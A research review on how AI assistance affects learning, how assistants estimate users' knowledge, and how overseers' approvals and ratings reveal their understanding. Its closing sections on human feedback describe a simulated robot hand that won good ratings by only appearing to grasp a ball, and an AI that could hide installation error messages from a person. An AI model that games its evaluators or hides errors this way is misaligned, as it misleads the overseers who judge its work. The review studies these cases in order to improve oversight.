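In an experiment reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people solved fraction problems. One group had GPT-5 for the first twelve problems and lost it without warning for the last three, while the other worked alone throughout. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, puts the average harm to later unaided work at 0.42 standard deviations across that project's trials, which had 1,222 participants. With an effect that large, a randomly chosen person from the unaided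 group would outscore one from the AI group about 62% of the time. The harm was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

Help from AI doesn't always have this effect. Fan also describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant raised 211 participants' unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. The gain was concentrated among people who used the assistant to explain concepts, and most of it lasted at least a week. Someone who produces a right answer with AI may therefore have learned a great deal from the exchange or nothing at all.

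In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether people's finished work shows what they know. They gave computer science students a quiz on web programming and then had them build a small game. Some students worked with an AI agent that edited their code, and others with a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. Among the 54 students analyzed, those with higher quiz scores built better games when they had the chatbot, but novices' games were as good as experts' when they had the agent.

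The novices still understood their own code less well than the experts did. Students in the agent group also scored much lower overall on questions about their code. Prior skill and the type of AI tool explained about 40% of the variation in understanding. Adding the quality of the finished game raised this only to 42%, so an observer who already knew a student's skill and tool would have learned little more about their understanding from the game.

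Even a follow-up task can give a misleading measure of what students understand. Students who had used the agent did slightly better when they later had to extend their games without it, but Balepur and colleagues found that the difference reversed after adjusting for the quality of the first version. The agent users apparently did well because they started with better code, not because they understood it. Both groups had some AI, so the study can't show how either would have compared with students who had none.

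Asking people to diagnose a fault may reveal more about what they understand. In *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026), researchers sabotaged working applications by removing code that handled delays and failed requests. Novices who had built theirs with unrestricted AI kept checking the buttons and other visible parts, although the fault was in how the program fetched its data.

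### Do better estimates improve learning?

More accurate estimates could help students, but few researchers have tested this in live tutoring. In *Investigating Knowledge Tracing Models using Simulated Students*, Zhang and MacLellan note that most studies of knowledge tracing use recorded answers, mainly because classroom experiments are difficult. They instead used a simulation, which is easier to run, to compare Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT) with a rule based on streaks of correct answers. The simulation exposed a programming error in one of the two.

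The Python course described earlier provides some of the best evidence from real students. Chung and colleagues randomly assigned students at ten Taipei high schools to practise either in a fixed order, from easy to hard, or in an order that depended on their estimated knowledge. Everyone had the same lessons and the same chatbot, which avoided giving answers away. The main analysis covers 770 students.

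The system estimated how many serious attempts a student would need to solve a standard problem. It assumed that this number falls towards a personal minimum with practice:

attempts after a problem = minimum + (attempts before − minimum) × e^−(speed × (1.2 + difficulty))

Difficulty runs from 0 for easy problems to 3 for very hard ones. If a student needs four attempts, with a minimum of one and a learning speed of 0.2, an easy problem lowers the number of attempts needed to 3.4 and a very hard one to 2.3. The system compared many possible combinations of starting level, minimum and speed, gave more weight to those that fitted the student's recent work, and used them to choose the difficulty of the next problem.

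After five months, students with the adaptive order scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than those with the fixed order on a written exam taken without AI. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen student from the adaptive group would outscore one from the fixed group about 54% of the time. The advantage was 0.22 standard deviations for beginners and almost zero for students who already knew some Python. Chung and colleagues equate the average advantage with six to nine months of schooling, though Chung told The Hechinger Report that this conversion was "not a perfect estimate".

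The gain is evidence that acting on estimates can help, but it depends on which students are counted. The main analysis left out final-year students, whose course was shorter and for whom the adaptive system started late. Including them reduced the effect to 0.12 and made it statistically insignificant.

The trial also can't show that accuracy produced the gain, because it compared adaptive practice with a fixed order and didn't vary how accurate the estimates were. The adaptive group got harder problems on average and, according to The Hechinger Report, spent about twice as long practising. The researchers attribute nearly all of the benefit to this extra engagement. They argue that harder problems alone don't explain the result, but their evidence is an analysis of only 28 students in an earlier pilot study. A cruder system that kept students equally engaged might have worked as well.

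Older experiments also give reason to doubt tutors' estimates of mastery. When Corbett and Anderson adjusted BKT's values to each student's error rate, the tutor predicted test scores better. But in later experiments, as Doroudi and Brunskill recount, weaker students still tended to score lower, even though the tutor had estimated that nearly all students had mastered the material.

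## When AI assistants fit explanations to the user

A general assistant can use its estimate of a user to choose what to explain and in how much detail, much as a tutoring program uses its estimate of a student to choose the next exercise. The best choice depends on what the user knows. Before deleting a firm's old customer records, for example, the assistant could define "archive" for the owner, skip the definition, or ask whether she has ever restored a record.

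Few researchers have tested whether fitting explanations to the user helps people. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 studies of conversational tutoring with LLMs. Only 20 explicitly estimated the learner's state, 14 used that estimate to choose what the tutor did next, and 10 measured whether people learned. One tested whether the learning lasted or carried over to new material. The reviewers conclude that LLM tutors can teach under the right conditions, but the review doesn't show that they work because they fit explanations to the learner.

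### Changing what the model is told

If an assistant adapts to people, its responses should change when the information about them changes. Borchers and Shou (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?*, tested this with 75 short episodes in which children solved equations in a tutoring program while a parent helped. Each prompt gave an LLM the problem, the child's right and wrong steps, the program's hints and suggested next step, the skills involved, and any chat between parent and child. The LLM then suggested messages for the parent to send.

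The researchers made five more versions of each prompt, removing from each version one item about the child or the program's help. Three LLMs (GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3) produced 1,350 responses. To measure how much removing an item changed the response, the researchers used a text-embedding model, which turned each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning.

Only one of the 15 tests was statistically significant, the one showing that the larger Llama's responses changed when the child's wrong steps were missing. This result could be luck, because 15 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have a 54% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

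Borchers and Shou conclude that the LLMs adapted very little, but their test made adaptation hard to detect. It counted a change only if two responses to the same episode differed more than randomly paired responses, nearly all of which came from different episodes. An LLM could drop all its advice about a child's mistake and still fail this test, because both responses would be about the same equation. The chat could also reveal a mistake that the researchers had removed elsewhere, as when a parent wrote, "you are missing division on constant 4". The study is therefore weak evidence that LLMs ignore information about a learner, and its models date from 2024.

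A more artificial experiment provides contrary evidence. In *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026) showed LLMs the route that a hypothetical learner had taken through a network with rewards along the way. The LLM could reveal one connection to help the learner find a better route. Most models' choices were closest to those of an ideal teacher who works out which connections the learner doesn't know about. LLMs can evidently use clear signs of a learner's gaps when the task is small. But prompts that encouraged them to infer what the learner didn't know did not reliably improve their later teaching.

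### Teaching and estimating at the same time

In a real conversation, an assistant has to find out what the person knows while it is explaining. In *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?*, Tio, Sinha and Varakantham (2026) tested whether LLMs could do this over up to 100 turns. They divided a topic, such as tariffs and sanctions, into at most 20 subtopics and recorded which ones depended on others. The LLM tutor had to choose a subtopic, ask a question about it and judge from the reply whether the student was making progress.

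All the students were simulated. Each needed a hidden number of successful exchanges to master a subtopic, and could not progress on it before mastering its prerequisites.

| What chose the next subtopic | Students who mastered everything |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23% |
| Random choice | 28% |
| A small trained program, with a separate LLM for the dialogue | 78% to 82% |
| GPT-5 mini or Gemini 3 Flash, told the hidden numbers | 100% |

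Tio and colleagues attribute the LLMs' failures to having to sequence topics, hold a dialogue and infer knowledge all at once. The last row suggests that inferring knowledge was the main problem. When the LLMs were given the amount of practice each subtopic required, they finished in about 32 and 34 turns, close to the ideal of 31. They could follow the prerequisites but couldn't tell from the dialogue when a student was ready to move on.

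The small program had an advantage because it had trained on the same kind of simulated student used in the test. The researchers also ran each LLM only 30 times. The results are a reason to separate the estimate from the conversation, but they don't show that real people would learn more that way.

### What people gained from 705 conversations

Lee, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWSIM*, provide evidence from people. They recorded 705 conversations with AI assistants, 372 about difficult competition mathematics and 333 about questions from professional fields such as psychology and education. A ten-question test sorted participants into novices, intermediates and advanced users, and each then had three conversations. Some participants used three different LLMs with the same simple instructions. Others used one LLM with three strategies:

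- **Adaptive:** The assistant judged the user's level again after every message. It gave novices one concept in plain language, intermediates one new step, and advanced users up to two.
- **Comprehensive:** It explained the answer, its background and related ideas in up to ten sentences, whatever the user's level.
- **Socratic:** It asked one question about the reasoning, sometimes after a short hint, and kept to two or three sentences.

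In mathematics, participants also took a test before and after each conversation. The researchers measured the gain as a share of the possible improvement, so someone who went from 4 to 7 out of 10 would have a gain of 0.5 (3 of a possible 6 points). The ratings in the table are on a ten-point scale.

| Mathematics participants | Number | Gain | How well explanations fitted their level | Overload | Exchanges |
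|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three strategies: novice | 20 | 0.12 | 3.4 | 3.9 | 13.1 |
| Three strategies: intermediate | 19 | 0.10 | 4.8 | 3.9 | 12.8 |
| Three strategies: advanced | 28 | 0.04 | 5.9 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| Three LLMs: novice | 21 | 0.02 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 7.9 |
| Three LLMs: intermediate | 17 | 0.17 | 5.7 | 2.6 | 6.9 |
| Three LLMs: advanced | 19 | −0.15 | 6.5 | 2.6 | 5.5 |

Lee and colleagues publish these human averages by knowledge level but not by strategy. They mention that the top-ranked strategy changed with the user's level, but their averages can't show whether people learned more from the adaptive assistant than from the other two. A direct comparison would not have isolated the effect of adapting either, because the adaptive assistant was also told to refuse requests for step-by-step walkthroughs.

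The gains were small. A novice who started with 4 out of 10 and gained 0.12 would get less than one more question right. Novices in the strategy group rated the fit at 3.4, or "mostly mismatched" on the scale, although a third of their conversations were with the assistant that tried to match their level. The negative gain among advanced users partly reflects how little room they had to improve, since someone who drops from 9 to 8 has a gain of −1.

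Across 123 mathematics participants, those who rated the conversations more highly tended to learn less (a correlation of −0.27). Among novices, those who thought the explanations fitted them better also tended to learn less (−0.32). A user's satisfaction is therefore not proof that an assistant judged her level correctly. These results don't show that well-fitted explanations harm learning, because explanations that take little effort to follow may simply feel like a good fit.

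### A simulated user who can absorb only so much

The researchers also built a simulator, KnowSim, to test assistants without recruiting people. An LLM divides the answer to a question into roughly 10 to 30 concepts and records which ones depend on others. The simulated user starts at one of four levels for each concept: unaware of it, struggling with it, partly familiar with it or sure of it. A good explanation moves the user up one level, but the user can't be sure of a concept until they are sure of all its prerequisites.

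She can also absorb only a limited amount per turn. Every concept that comes up adds to her load, by 1.75 if she was unaware of it, 1 if she was struggling, 0.7 if she was partly familiar with it and 0.35 if she was sure of it. Her capacity is about 55% of the number of concepts in the graph. When the load exceeds it, each explanation moves her only part of the way to the next level:

share of a level gained = 1 / (1 + ((load − capacity) / capacity)²)

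One problem about arranging coloured lamps involves 14 concepts, which gives a capacity of 8. Suppose a reply covers ten of these concepts, and a novice is unaware of six and struggling with the other four. Her load is 14.5, so she gains only 60% of a level on each concept that her prerequisites allow her to learn, and needs a later turn to complete the level. An expert who is sure of all ten has a load of 3.5.

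Lee and colleagues tested the simulator on pairs of strategies or LLMs for which people's results clearly differed. KnowSim's results favoured the same one as people's results in 73% of comparisons in mathematics and 74% in the professional fields. The two matched in all 13 comparisons for mathematics novices but in only half of those for mathematics intermediates, which is no better than chance. Many of the comparisons use the same conversations, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent comparisons would. On overall quality, the only measure that simpler simulators could also produce, KnowSim matched people's results in 17 of 22 comparisons, while the best simpler simulator did so in 16.

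In the study's simulations, nine LLMs explained concepts to simulated users, and the researchers sorted more than 200,000 of these explanations by their effect on the user. Simulated novices could not follow 65% of the explanations, either because they lacked a prerequisite (37%) or because the reply overloaded them (28%). For simulated advanced users, 89% were redundant.

Those percentages depend heavily on how the researchers set up the simulated users. Advanced users began sure of 80% of the concepts, so an assistant that picked concepts at random would have been redundant at least 80% of the time. Novices began unaware of half the concepts and struggling with another 30%, which put many of the rest out of reach. Simulated users also worked through 71% to 78% of the concepts, whereas real people touched on only 48% to 56%, probably because they skipped what they didn't need. The simulation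 doesn't establish how often assistants explain too much to real experts or too soon to real novices, though they may well do both.

### Right and wrong descriptions of the user

Even if people prefer an assistant's responses when it has a description of the user, the description may not have to be correct. Arroyo Gallego, Ruiz Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *PresenceBench*, tested this by giving LLMs wrong descriptions as well as right ones. The descriptions were not about knowledge. They gave percentages for a user's "readiness", "flow" and "stability", meaning roughly her capacity, focus and steadiness at that moment. Each LLM responded under five conditions:

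1. no description of the user
2. the correct description
3. a wrong description in the same format
4. the correct description, with instructions on how to respond to such a user
5. a wrong description, with the instructions that went with it

Raters compared pairs of responses without knowing which condition had produced them. In the table, 0.5 means no preference, and higher numbers mean raters preferred the responses based on the correct description.

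| Model | Description vs none | Description and instructions vs none | Correct vs wrong description | Correct vs wrong, both with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

Raters tended to prefer responses based on a description of the user to those without one, and the preference was statistically significant in three of the eight comparisons. But none of the LLMs did clearly better with the correct description than with a wrong one. The benefit may have come from the general request to adapt or from length limits in the instructions.

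The samples were too small to settle this. Each figure rests on about 30 pairs, so Claude's 0.50 for correct against wrong descriptions could plausibly be from 0.33 to 0.65. Most pairs had only one rater, and when a second person rated a sample, the two agreed only moderately on which response was better. The researchers also invented the user states, so the raters were judging what would suit someone else. Arroyo Gallego and colleagues present the results as exploratory. They work for Area2, the company that developed this way of describing users.

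Studies of how well assistants infer knowledge still need the wrong-description condition. If an assistant explains a database to the owner equally well whether it believes she is a novice or an engineer, the quality of the explanation doesn't depend on its estimate of her knowledge.

### Explaining too much and too little

An unnecessary explanation wastes time and may irritate the reader. A missing one can leave her confused or lead her into a costly mistake. If the assistant can put a rough cost on each error, it should leave an explanation out only when:

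chance she already knows > cost of a missing explanation / (cost of a missing explanation + cost of an unnecessary one)

Suppose that reading an unnecessary definition of "archive" takes the owner ten seconds, and that she would be confused for a minute if she needed the definition and didn't get it. The assistant should skip the definition if the chance that she knows the word is above 60/70, or 86%. A reminder that deletion is permanent also takes ten seconds to read, but she could lose five hours of work if she didn't know this. The assistant should leave the reminder out only if it is more than 99.9% sure she knows. Tutoring programs typically apply one threshold of 95% to every skill, which would lead the assistant to include the definition too often and the reminder not often enough.

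The formula treats each explanation separately, but the length of a reply can itself cause problems. If the assistant adds ten definitions, the owner may start skimming and miss the warning, so explaining too much can lead to the same mistake as explaining too little. The human evidence for such harm is mixed. Among advanced mathematics participants in Lee and colleagues' study, those who felt more overloaded tended to gain less (a correlation of −0.30), but across all levels the correlation was close to zero (−0.05). KnowSim is built on the assumption that overload slows learning, so its results aren't evidence for that effect. An assistant can reduce the risk by starting with the point that would be most harmful to miss and offering the definitions separately.

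Adapting an explanation to the user can also remove information she needs. In one PresenceBench scenario, a user reports sudden weakness on one side of the body and trouble speaking. The assistant needs to tell her to call emergency services immediately, however tired or unfocused she seems. Across the safety cases, raters found serious failures in 6 of 72 responses written with the correct description and instructions, compared with 1 of 72 written without them. The difference could be due to chance, but it is a reason to exempt essential warnings from any adjustment.

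### Letting users see and correct the estimate

Users can't correct an estimate they don't know about. The LLMs in PresenceBench were instructed to adapt silently and to mention the description only if asked. The adaptive assistant in Lee and colleagues' study treated people as novices whenever it was unsure. An expert who wrote short messages could therefore get explanations meant for beginners, and asking for a full walkthrough wouldn't have helped.

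Hooshyar and colleagues argue that tutors built on LLMs should include an explicit learner model, because an LLM's judgements about a student are hard to inspect. The same argument applies to general assistants. The dashboard that Chen and colleagues built for Llama let users see and change the model's estimates of personal attributes such as education. The owner would find a statement about her knowledge more useful, such as "I'm assuming you know what an archive is but haven't restored a record before." She could correct it in a few words and notice if the assistant later stopped applying it. This is a risk because LLMs can lose track of a user's level, as in a study cited by Adak and colleagues where LLMs tutoring Spanish drifted away from the learner's level during long conversations.

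The main objection is that people often misjudge what they know. Suppose 60% of owners can restore a record. Of these, 90% say they can, but so do 40% of the owners who can't. If an owner says she can, the probability that she can rises from 60% to 77%. If she says she can't, it falls to 20%, so that answer is much stronger evidence.

This suggests treating the two corrections differently. When a user says she doesn't know something, the assistant can explain it at once. When she says she does, it can drop the definitions but should keep a short warning wherever a mistake would be serious. Asking about experience ("Have you restored a record before?") should also work better than asking for a self-rating, because she only has to remember what she has done. These suggestions are inferred from what is known about self-judgement. None of the experiments in this section tested whether people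 learn more when they can correct the assistant's estimate.

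## Judging an overseer's understanding before deferring or acting

When the assistant asked the owner for permission to archive and delete her records, she became its overseer, a person who reviews, approves or corrects what an AI system does. The assistant's estimate of her knowledge now affects how it responds to her decisions, as well as how it explains things to her. If it overestimates her understanding, it may act on a permission she would have refused had she understood the plan. It may also underestimate her and dismiss an objection based on something she knows and it doesn't.

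### How much an approval proves

Suppose an overseer approves 90% of the plans she understands and 60% of those she doesn't. People can approve what they don't understand because they trust the assistant or are in a hurry. If the assistant starts with a 50% estimate that she understands a plan, her approval raises that estimate only to 60%.

The assistant can then use a comprehension check, a question or task that shows whether someone understood. For example, it could ask the owner what her staff will see if they search for a customer from ten years ago. Suppose 90% of people who understand the plan pass such a check, and 25% of those who don't understand it also pass. The table covers 200 plans, half of which the overseer understands.

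| Evidence so far | Plans she understands | Plans she doesn't | Chance that she understands |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| She approves | 90 | 60 | 60% |
| She also passes one check | 81 | 15 | 84% |
| She also passes a second check | 73 | 4 | 95% |

If she approves the plan but fails the first check, the chance falls to 17%. The second check raises the estimate this much only if it is independent of the first, so asking two questions that she can answer by repeating the same sentence of the plan is little better than asking one.

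Whether 84% is enough depends on the costs. Another check is worth making if:

chance she doesn't understand × share of misunderstandings the check catches × cost of acting on a misunderstanding > cost of asking

Suppose acting against the owner's real wishes would lose her five hours of work. Many misunderstandings do no harm, because she would have approved the plan anyway. If one in ten leads to the loss, acting on a misunderstanding loses her 30 minutes on average. A check takes two minutes, including any further explanation, and catches 75% of misunderstandings. If there is a 40% chance that she has misunderstood the plan she approved, a check saves an average of 0.40 × 0.75 × 30 = 9 minutes, so the assistant should ask. A second check would still save 3.5 minutes if she passed the first, but a third would save only 1.1 minutes, less than it takes, so the assistant should then act. With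 these figures, the assistant should stop checking once the probability that she understands reaches 91%.

The assistant can also make mistakes less harmful. If it kept the deleted records recoverable for a month, a misunderstanding might take 20 minutes to fix instead of five hours, and it could act on her approval without any check. People who supervise AI agents seem to want this. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers what would make them give coding agents more autonomy. More than half of the responses called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible.

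An approval is even weaker evidence of understanding when it comes from someone who approves nearly everything. In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 66,329 interactions between developers and an AI tool at a large technology company. Accepted suggestions tended to involve developers and projects with higher past acceptance rates. Habit is one possible explanation, but those developers may have been getting better suggestions.

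### What people understand of the AI work they accept

The 90% and 60% are invented, but an experiment with programmers produced a similar result. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) had 86 Python programmers judge AI-written assertions, which are statements in a program about what should be true at a certain point. The programmers were right on 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. If each judgement was a simple yes or no, they accepted 51% of the incorrect assertions. A programmer's acceptance would then raise the chance that an assertion is correct from 50% to only 59%.

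People can also be confident about work they have not examined closely enough. In an experiment by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people had a coding agent write short Python functions. They could submit a function once it had passed some automatic checks and they were satisfied with it. The researchers had told them the checks covered only basic functionality. The checks missed 71 defects in the agent's code, and participants left 43 of them unresolved. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the solution 4 or 5 out of 5.

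People were almost as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed it (4.12 against 4.30 in the first round). Time was a better guide, at 5.8 minutes for missed defects and 10.8 for fixed ones, though part of this gap is the time needed to fix a defect once it is found. Ratings of how thoroughly they had checked also differed, at 3.49 for missed defects and 4.14 for fixed ones. Someone who missed a defect may still have understood every line of the code and forgotten a requirement. But an agent that treated these submissions as proof of careful review would often have been wrong.

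In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) tested understanding more directly. Their 35 participants wrote one short Java method by themselves and another with an LLM, revising each until it passed the researchers' tests. The researchers then planted errors in both methods and in a third the participants had never seen, and asked them to find the errors.

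| | Wrote it themselves | Wrote it with the LLM | Had never seen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent looking | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Found errors they recognized from memory | 59.3% | 34.3% | – |

People understood code they had produced with the LLM less well than code they had written themselves, but considerably better than unfamiliar code. The first difference was modest and only just statistically significant, though it might widen with larger programs, as some participants expected. Ten participants admitted to checking the generated code only superficially, and one described being done once the tests passed.

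Participants' self-ratings were somewhat useful, since each extra point on a five-point scale was associated with 20% less time per error found. But 18 of the 33 people who gave ratings rated both methods the same. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), a study of programmers adding to existing code with GitHub Copilot, one participant passed all 13 tests but scored 5 out of 13 for understanding.

How people approve changes may indicate their understanding better than whether they approve them. In the web-programming experiment by Balepur and colleagues, agent users who accepted changes file by file scored 0.78 on questions about their code, compared with 0.62 for those whose changes were accepted automatically when they sent another prompt. But the groups had only seven and six people, and the file-by-file group had also done better on the earlier skills quiz.

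Even careful reviewers may not look closely at everything they approve. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Actions such as running a command can delete data without leaving a trace in the code. In another survey, *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), only 25% of 116 respondents said they read every line of AI-written code before running it, and 93% agreed that AI had solved a problem for them that they then didn't understand. Both surveys relied on self-reports, and Wu and colleagues did not aim for a representative sample.

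There is less evidence about plans and analyses than about code. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies in which people checked the recorded steps of a computer-using agent. With the standard display, they missed small errors that had large effects. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy. A clearer display can therefore make an overseer more confident in her approval without making that approval better evidence that the agent's work is correct.

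### Consent and explaining back in medicine

Doctors and medical researchers have to obtain consent from people who know much less about the subject than they do. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2015) combined 103 studies of trial participants. About 76% understood one of their most basic rights, that they could withdraw at any time, and 75% understood the nature of the study.

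People can feel informed without understanding. In *Struggling with extensive informed consent procedures for cancer trials*, most patients reported a high level of comprehension, yet 20% could not correctly name their own cancer diagnosis. Understanding isn't always poor, however. In *Understanding Informed Consent*, a Romanian study that used a standard consent scenario, participants averaged 6.81 out of 8. The questionnaire had no validated pass mark, so this score doesn't show how many understood enough to decide.

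Research staff may believe they are checking participants' understanding when they aren't. In *An evaluation of the process of informed consent*, 88% of research staff said they confirmed that participants understood, but most did so by asking whether there were any questions. The paper also cites an earlier analysis of 82 recorded consent discussions, which found no confirmation of understanding in nearly 83% of them. The two figures come from different groups, so they don't prove that the 88% were mistaken. But asking for questions is a weak check, because a person who has missed a key fact may not know there is anything to ask about. The tutors' question "Do you understand?" has a similar weakness, since strong and weak students said yes about equally often.

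A stronger alternative is teach-back, in which the patient explains the information in their own words and the clinician corrects any mistakes. *Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* cites a meta-analysis in which interactive methods, particularly those with feedback or teach-back, appeared to work better than written or audiovisual material alone. It also describes an emergency department study in which teach-back was associated with better retention of discharge instructions, regardless of age or education. However, few trials have tested the method in surgery, and only 17% of internal medicine residents in a 2021 survey said they routinely used it.

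Teach-back, which means asking someone to explain a thing in their own words, both measures understanding and improves it. If the owner explains that archived records will still appear in ordinary searches, the assistant learns that she has misunderstood and can correct her before it acts. The assistant also needs to check her explanation after the correction, because she may only be repeating what it told her.

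The choice of question also matters. *Chatbot-Based Assessment of Code Understanding in Automated Programming Assessment Systems* (2026) describes a system that questioned students about their own programs. The students correctly answered more than 80% of questions about the code's structure, but fewer than 50% of questions about what it would do when it ran. For the owner, "Which records will I move?" is a question about structure. "What will your staff see when they search for a record?" is about a consequence, so it is harder to answer by copying from the plan.

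### Wants and beliefs behind the same answer

People can be less likely to approve a plan they understand if it has a drawback, whereas the example with 90% and 60% assumed they are more likely to. Suppose that archived records won't appear in ordinary searches, and the assistant doesn't know whether the owner needs them to or whether she understands that they won't. If the four combinations of need and understanding are equally likely, her approval changes the odds as follows.

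| What she needs | What she believes | Chance that she approves | Share of all approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't need to search old records | They won't appear (true) | 95% | 33% |
| Doesn't need to search old records | They will appear (false) | 95% | 33% |
| Needs to search old records | They won't appear (true) | 5% | 2% |
| Needs to search old records | They will appear (false) | 95% | 33% |

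Her approval lowers the chance that she understands the plan from 50% to 34%, because the owners who refuse are mostly those who understand it and need to search the records. If the assistant knows that she needs to search them, the chance falls to 5%, and her approval is strong evidence that she has misunderstood. If it knows that she doesn't need to, her approval is not evidence either way.

The calculation behind the table is a standard one:

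chance of a goal and belief, given the actions ∝ chance of that goal and belief beforehand × chance of the actions, given that goal and belief

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) applies the same idea to a series of actions by listing the possible combinations of goal and starting situation and multiplying the weight of each by the probability of every new action. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) uses a model of this kind to explain how people infer from someone's movements what that person wants, believes and has seen.

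All such models need an assumption about how goals and beliefs lead to actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that this assumption can't be inferred from behaviour alone. If the owner approves every plan, she may like the plans and choose well, dislike them all and consistently choose what she likes least, or have no preference and always say yes. All three explanations fit any number of approvals.

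Armstrong and Mindermann argue that favoring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. A description that reverses both a person's preferences and the way she chooses is barely longer than the original, and "always says yes" may be the shortest description of all. Unlike the identifiability problem in learner models, which a better set of questions could often resolve, this one would remain even with a complete record of what someone would do in every situation.

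The inference may still be possible in practice. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an AI system needs assumptions about what people want or how they reason, and that it can't get these from observation alone. They point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so people must share some of these assumptions. For example, an assistant can reasonably assume that an owner who says she needs her old records isn't trying to lose them.

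When a person's goal is known, their actions can reveal mistaken beliefs. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, assumed that people who act badly may be acting sensibly on a wrong idea of how things work. Their program used people's actions in tasks with known goals to infer which beliefs about cause and effect made those actions most probable. It could then use those beliefs to estimate what the person was trying to do in a new task.

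In a test with 12 people playing a game in which the player lands a spacecraft, the beliefs the method inferred explained the players' actions better than the game's real physics did. The program then helped each player by working out where they were trying to go and choosing the control that would actually take the craft there.

The method needs tasks with different goals, because if a player aims for only one landing site, every action is consistent with the player believing that all controls lead there. Reddy and colleagues add that the method could in principle work with unknown goals, but that this usually makes the correct beliefs too difficult to learn. This suggests that the assistant should ask the owner what she needs the records for before trying to infer what she believes about the plan.

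### Feedback from someone who saw only part of what happened

Overseers also rate AI systems' finished work, and developers often use these ratings to train the systems, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The ratings depend on what the overseers believe happened. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early example in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Some gave the hand good ratings when it was only in front of the ball, because it seemed from the camera's angle to be holding the ball.

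A system that knew what these evaluators believed could have concluded that they valued grasping, instead of learning to hold its hand in front of the ball. Lang and Forré describe the difference with two sums over the features of a piece of work, such as whether a program runs or has a security flaw:

rating = sum of (how much of each feature the person believes is there × how much she values it)

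real worth to her = sum of (how much of each feature is really there × how much she values it)

In one example, a person rates several programs without noticing that one has a security flaw. Suppose she values working code at +5 and gives that program a 5. As far as she knows, none of the programs has a flaw, so her ratings would be the same whether she hated security flaws or loved them. A system trained on these ratings could conclude that flaws are harmless or even desirable.

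Suppose she then rates another working program with the same flaw, but notices it and gives a −3. A system that takes her ratings at face value has different scores for two programs with identical features. A system that knows she missed the flaw the first time and noticed it the second can infer that she values the flaw at −3 − 5 = −8, and that the first program was worth −3 to her even though she gave it a 5.

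The inference works under certain conditions. The system has to know which features matter to her, what each piece of work really contains and what she believed about it. Her ratings must then leave no uncertainty about anything that affects the real worth of a possible outcome. One way to guarantee this is for the combinations of features she believed she saw to be varied enough that weighted sums of them can produce every combination that could really occur. Lang and Forré write the remaining ambiguity as:

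ambiguity = Λ(ker(E) ∩ V)

Here V is the set of values she might plausibly hold, and E turns her values into ratings. The kernel ker(E) contains every change to her values that would leave all her ratings the same, and Λ gives the resulting change in the real worth of outcomes. The ambiguity disappears if no plausible change in ker(E) affects any outcome's real worth. Prior knowledge about her values can help by making V smaller. In the example, the extra program removes the ambiguity because her rating of it depends on how she values security flaws.

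An earlier paper, *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024), reaches a similar result for people who choose between two records of an AI's work. It also describes a case that a correct model of the person's beliefs can't resolve, in which an AI installs software and can hide error messages. A successful installation looks the same to the person whether or not the AI would have hidden an error, so her choices reveal only the average value she places on the two cases. Any system that learns from those choices has to guess how much she minds the hiding.

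In four small simulations, ordinary RLHF never learned the best behaviour, while a version that accounted for the person's beliefs learned it in three. The researchers attributed one of those successes to luck, because some ambiguity remained in that case too. They also proved that without ambiguity, small errors in the model of the person's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

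That proof is encouraging, but it applies only when errors are sufficiently small, and the evidence on how well LLMs judge what people know gives little reason to expect errors that small. Lang and Forré propose using large AI models to represent an evaluator's beliefs, but they haven't tested this yet. It may often be easier to show the overseer more of what happened, or to ask her what she thinks happened, than to infer her beliefs from her ratings.

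### When the overseer knows something the AI doesn't

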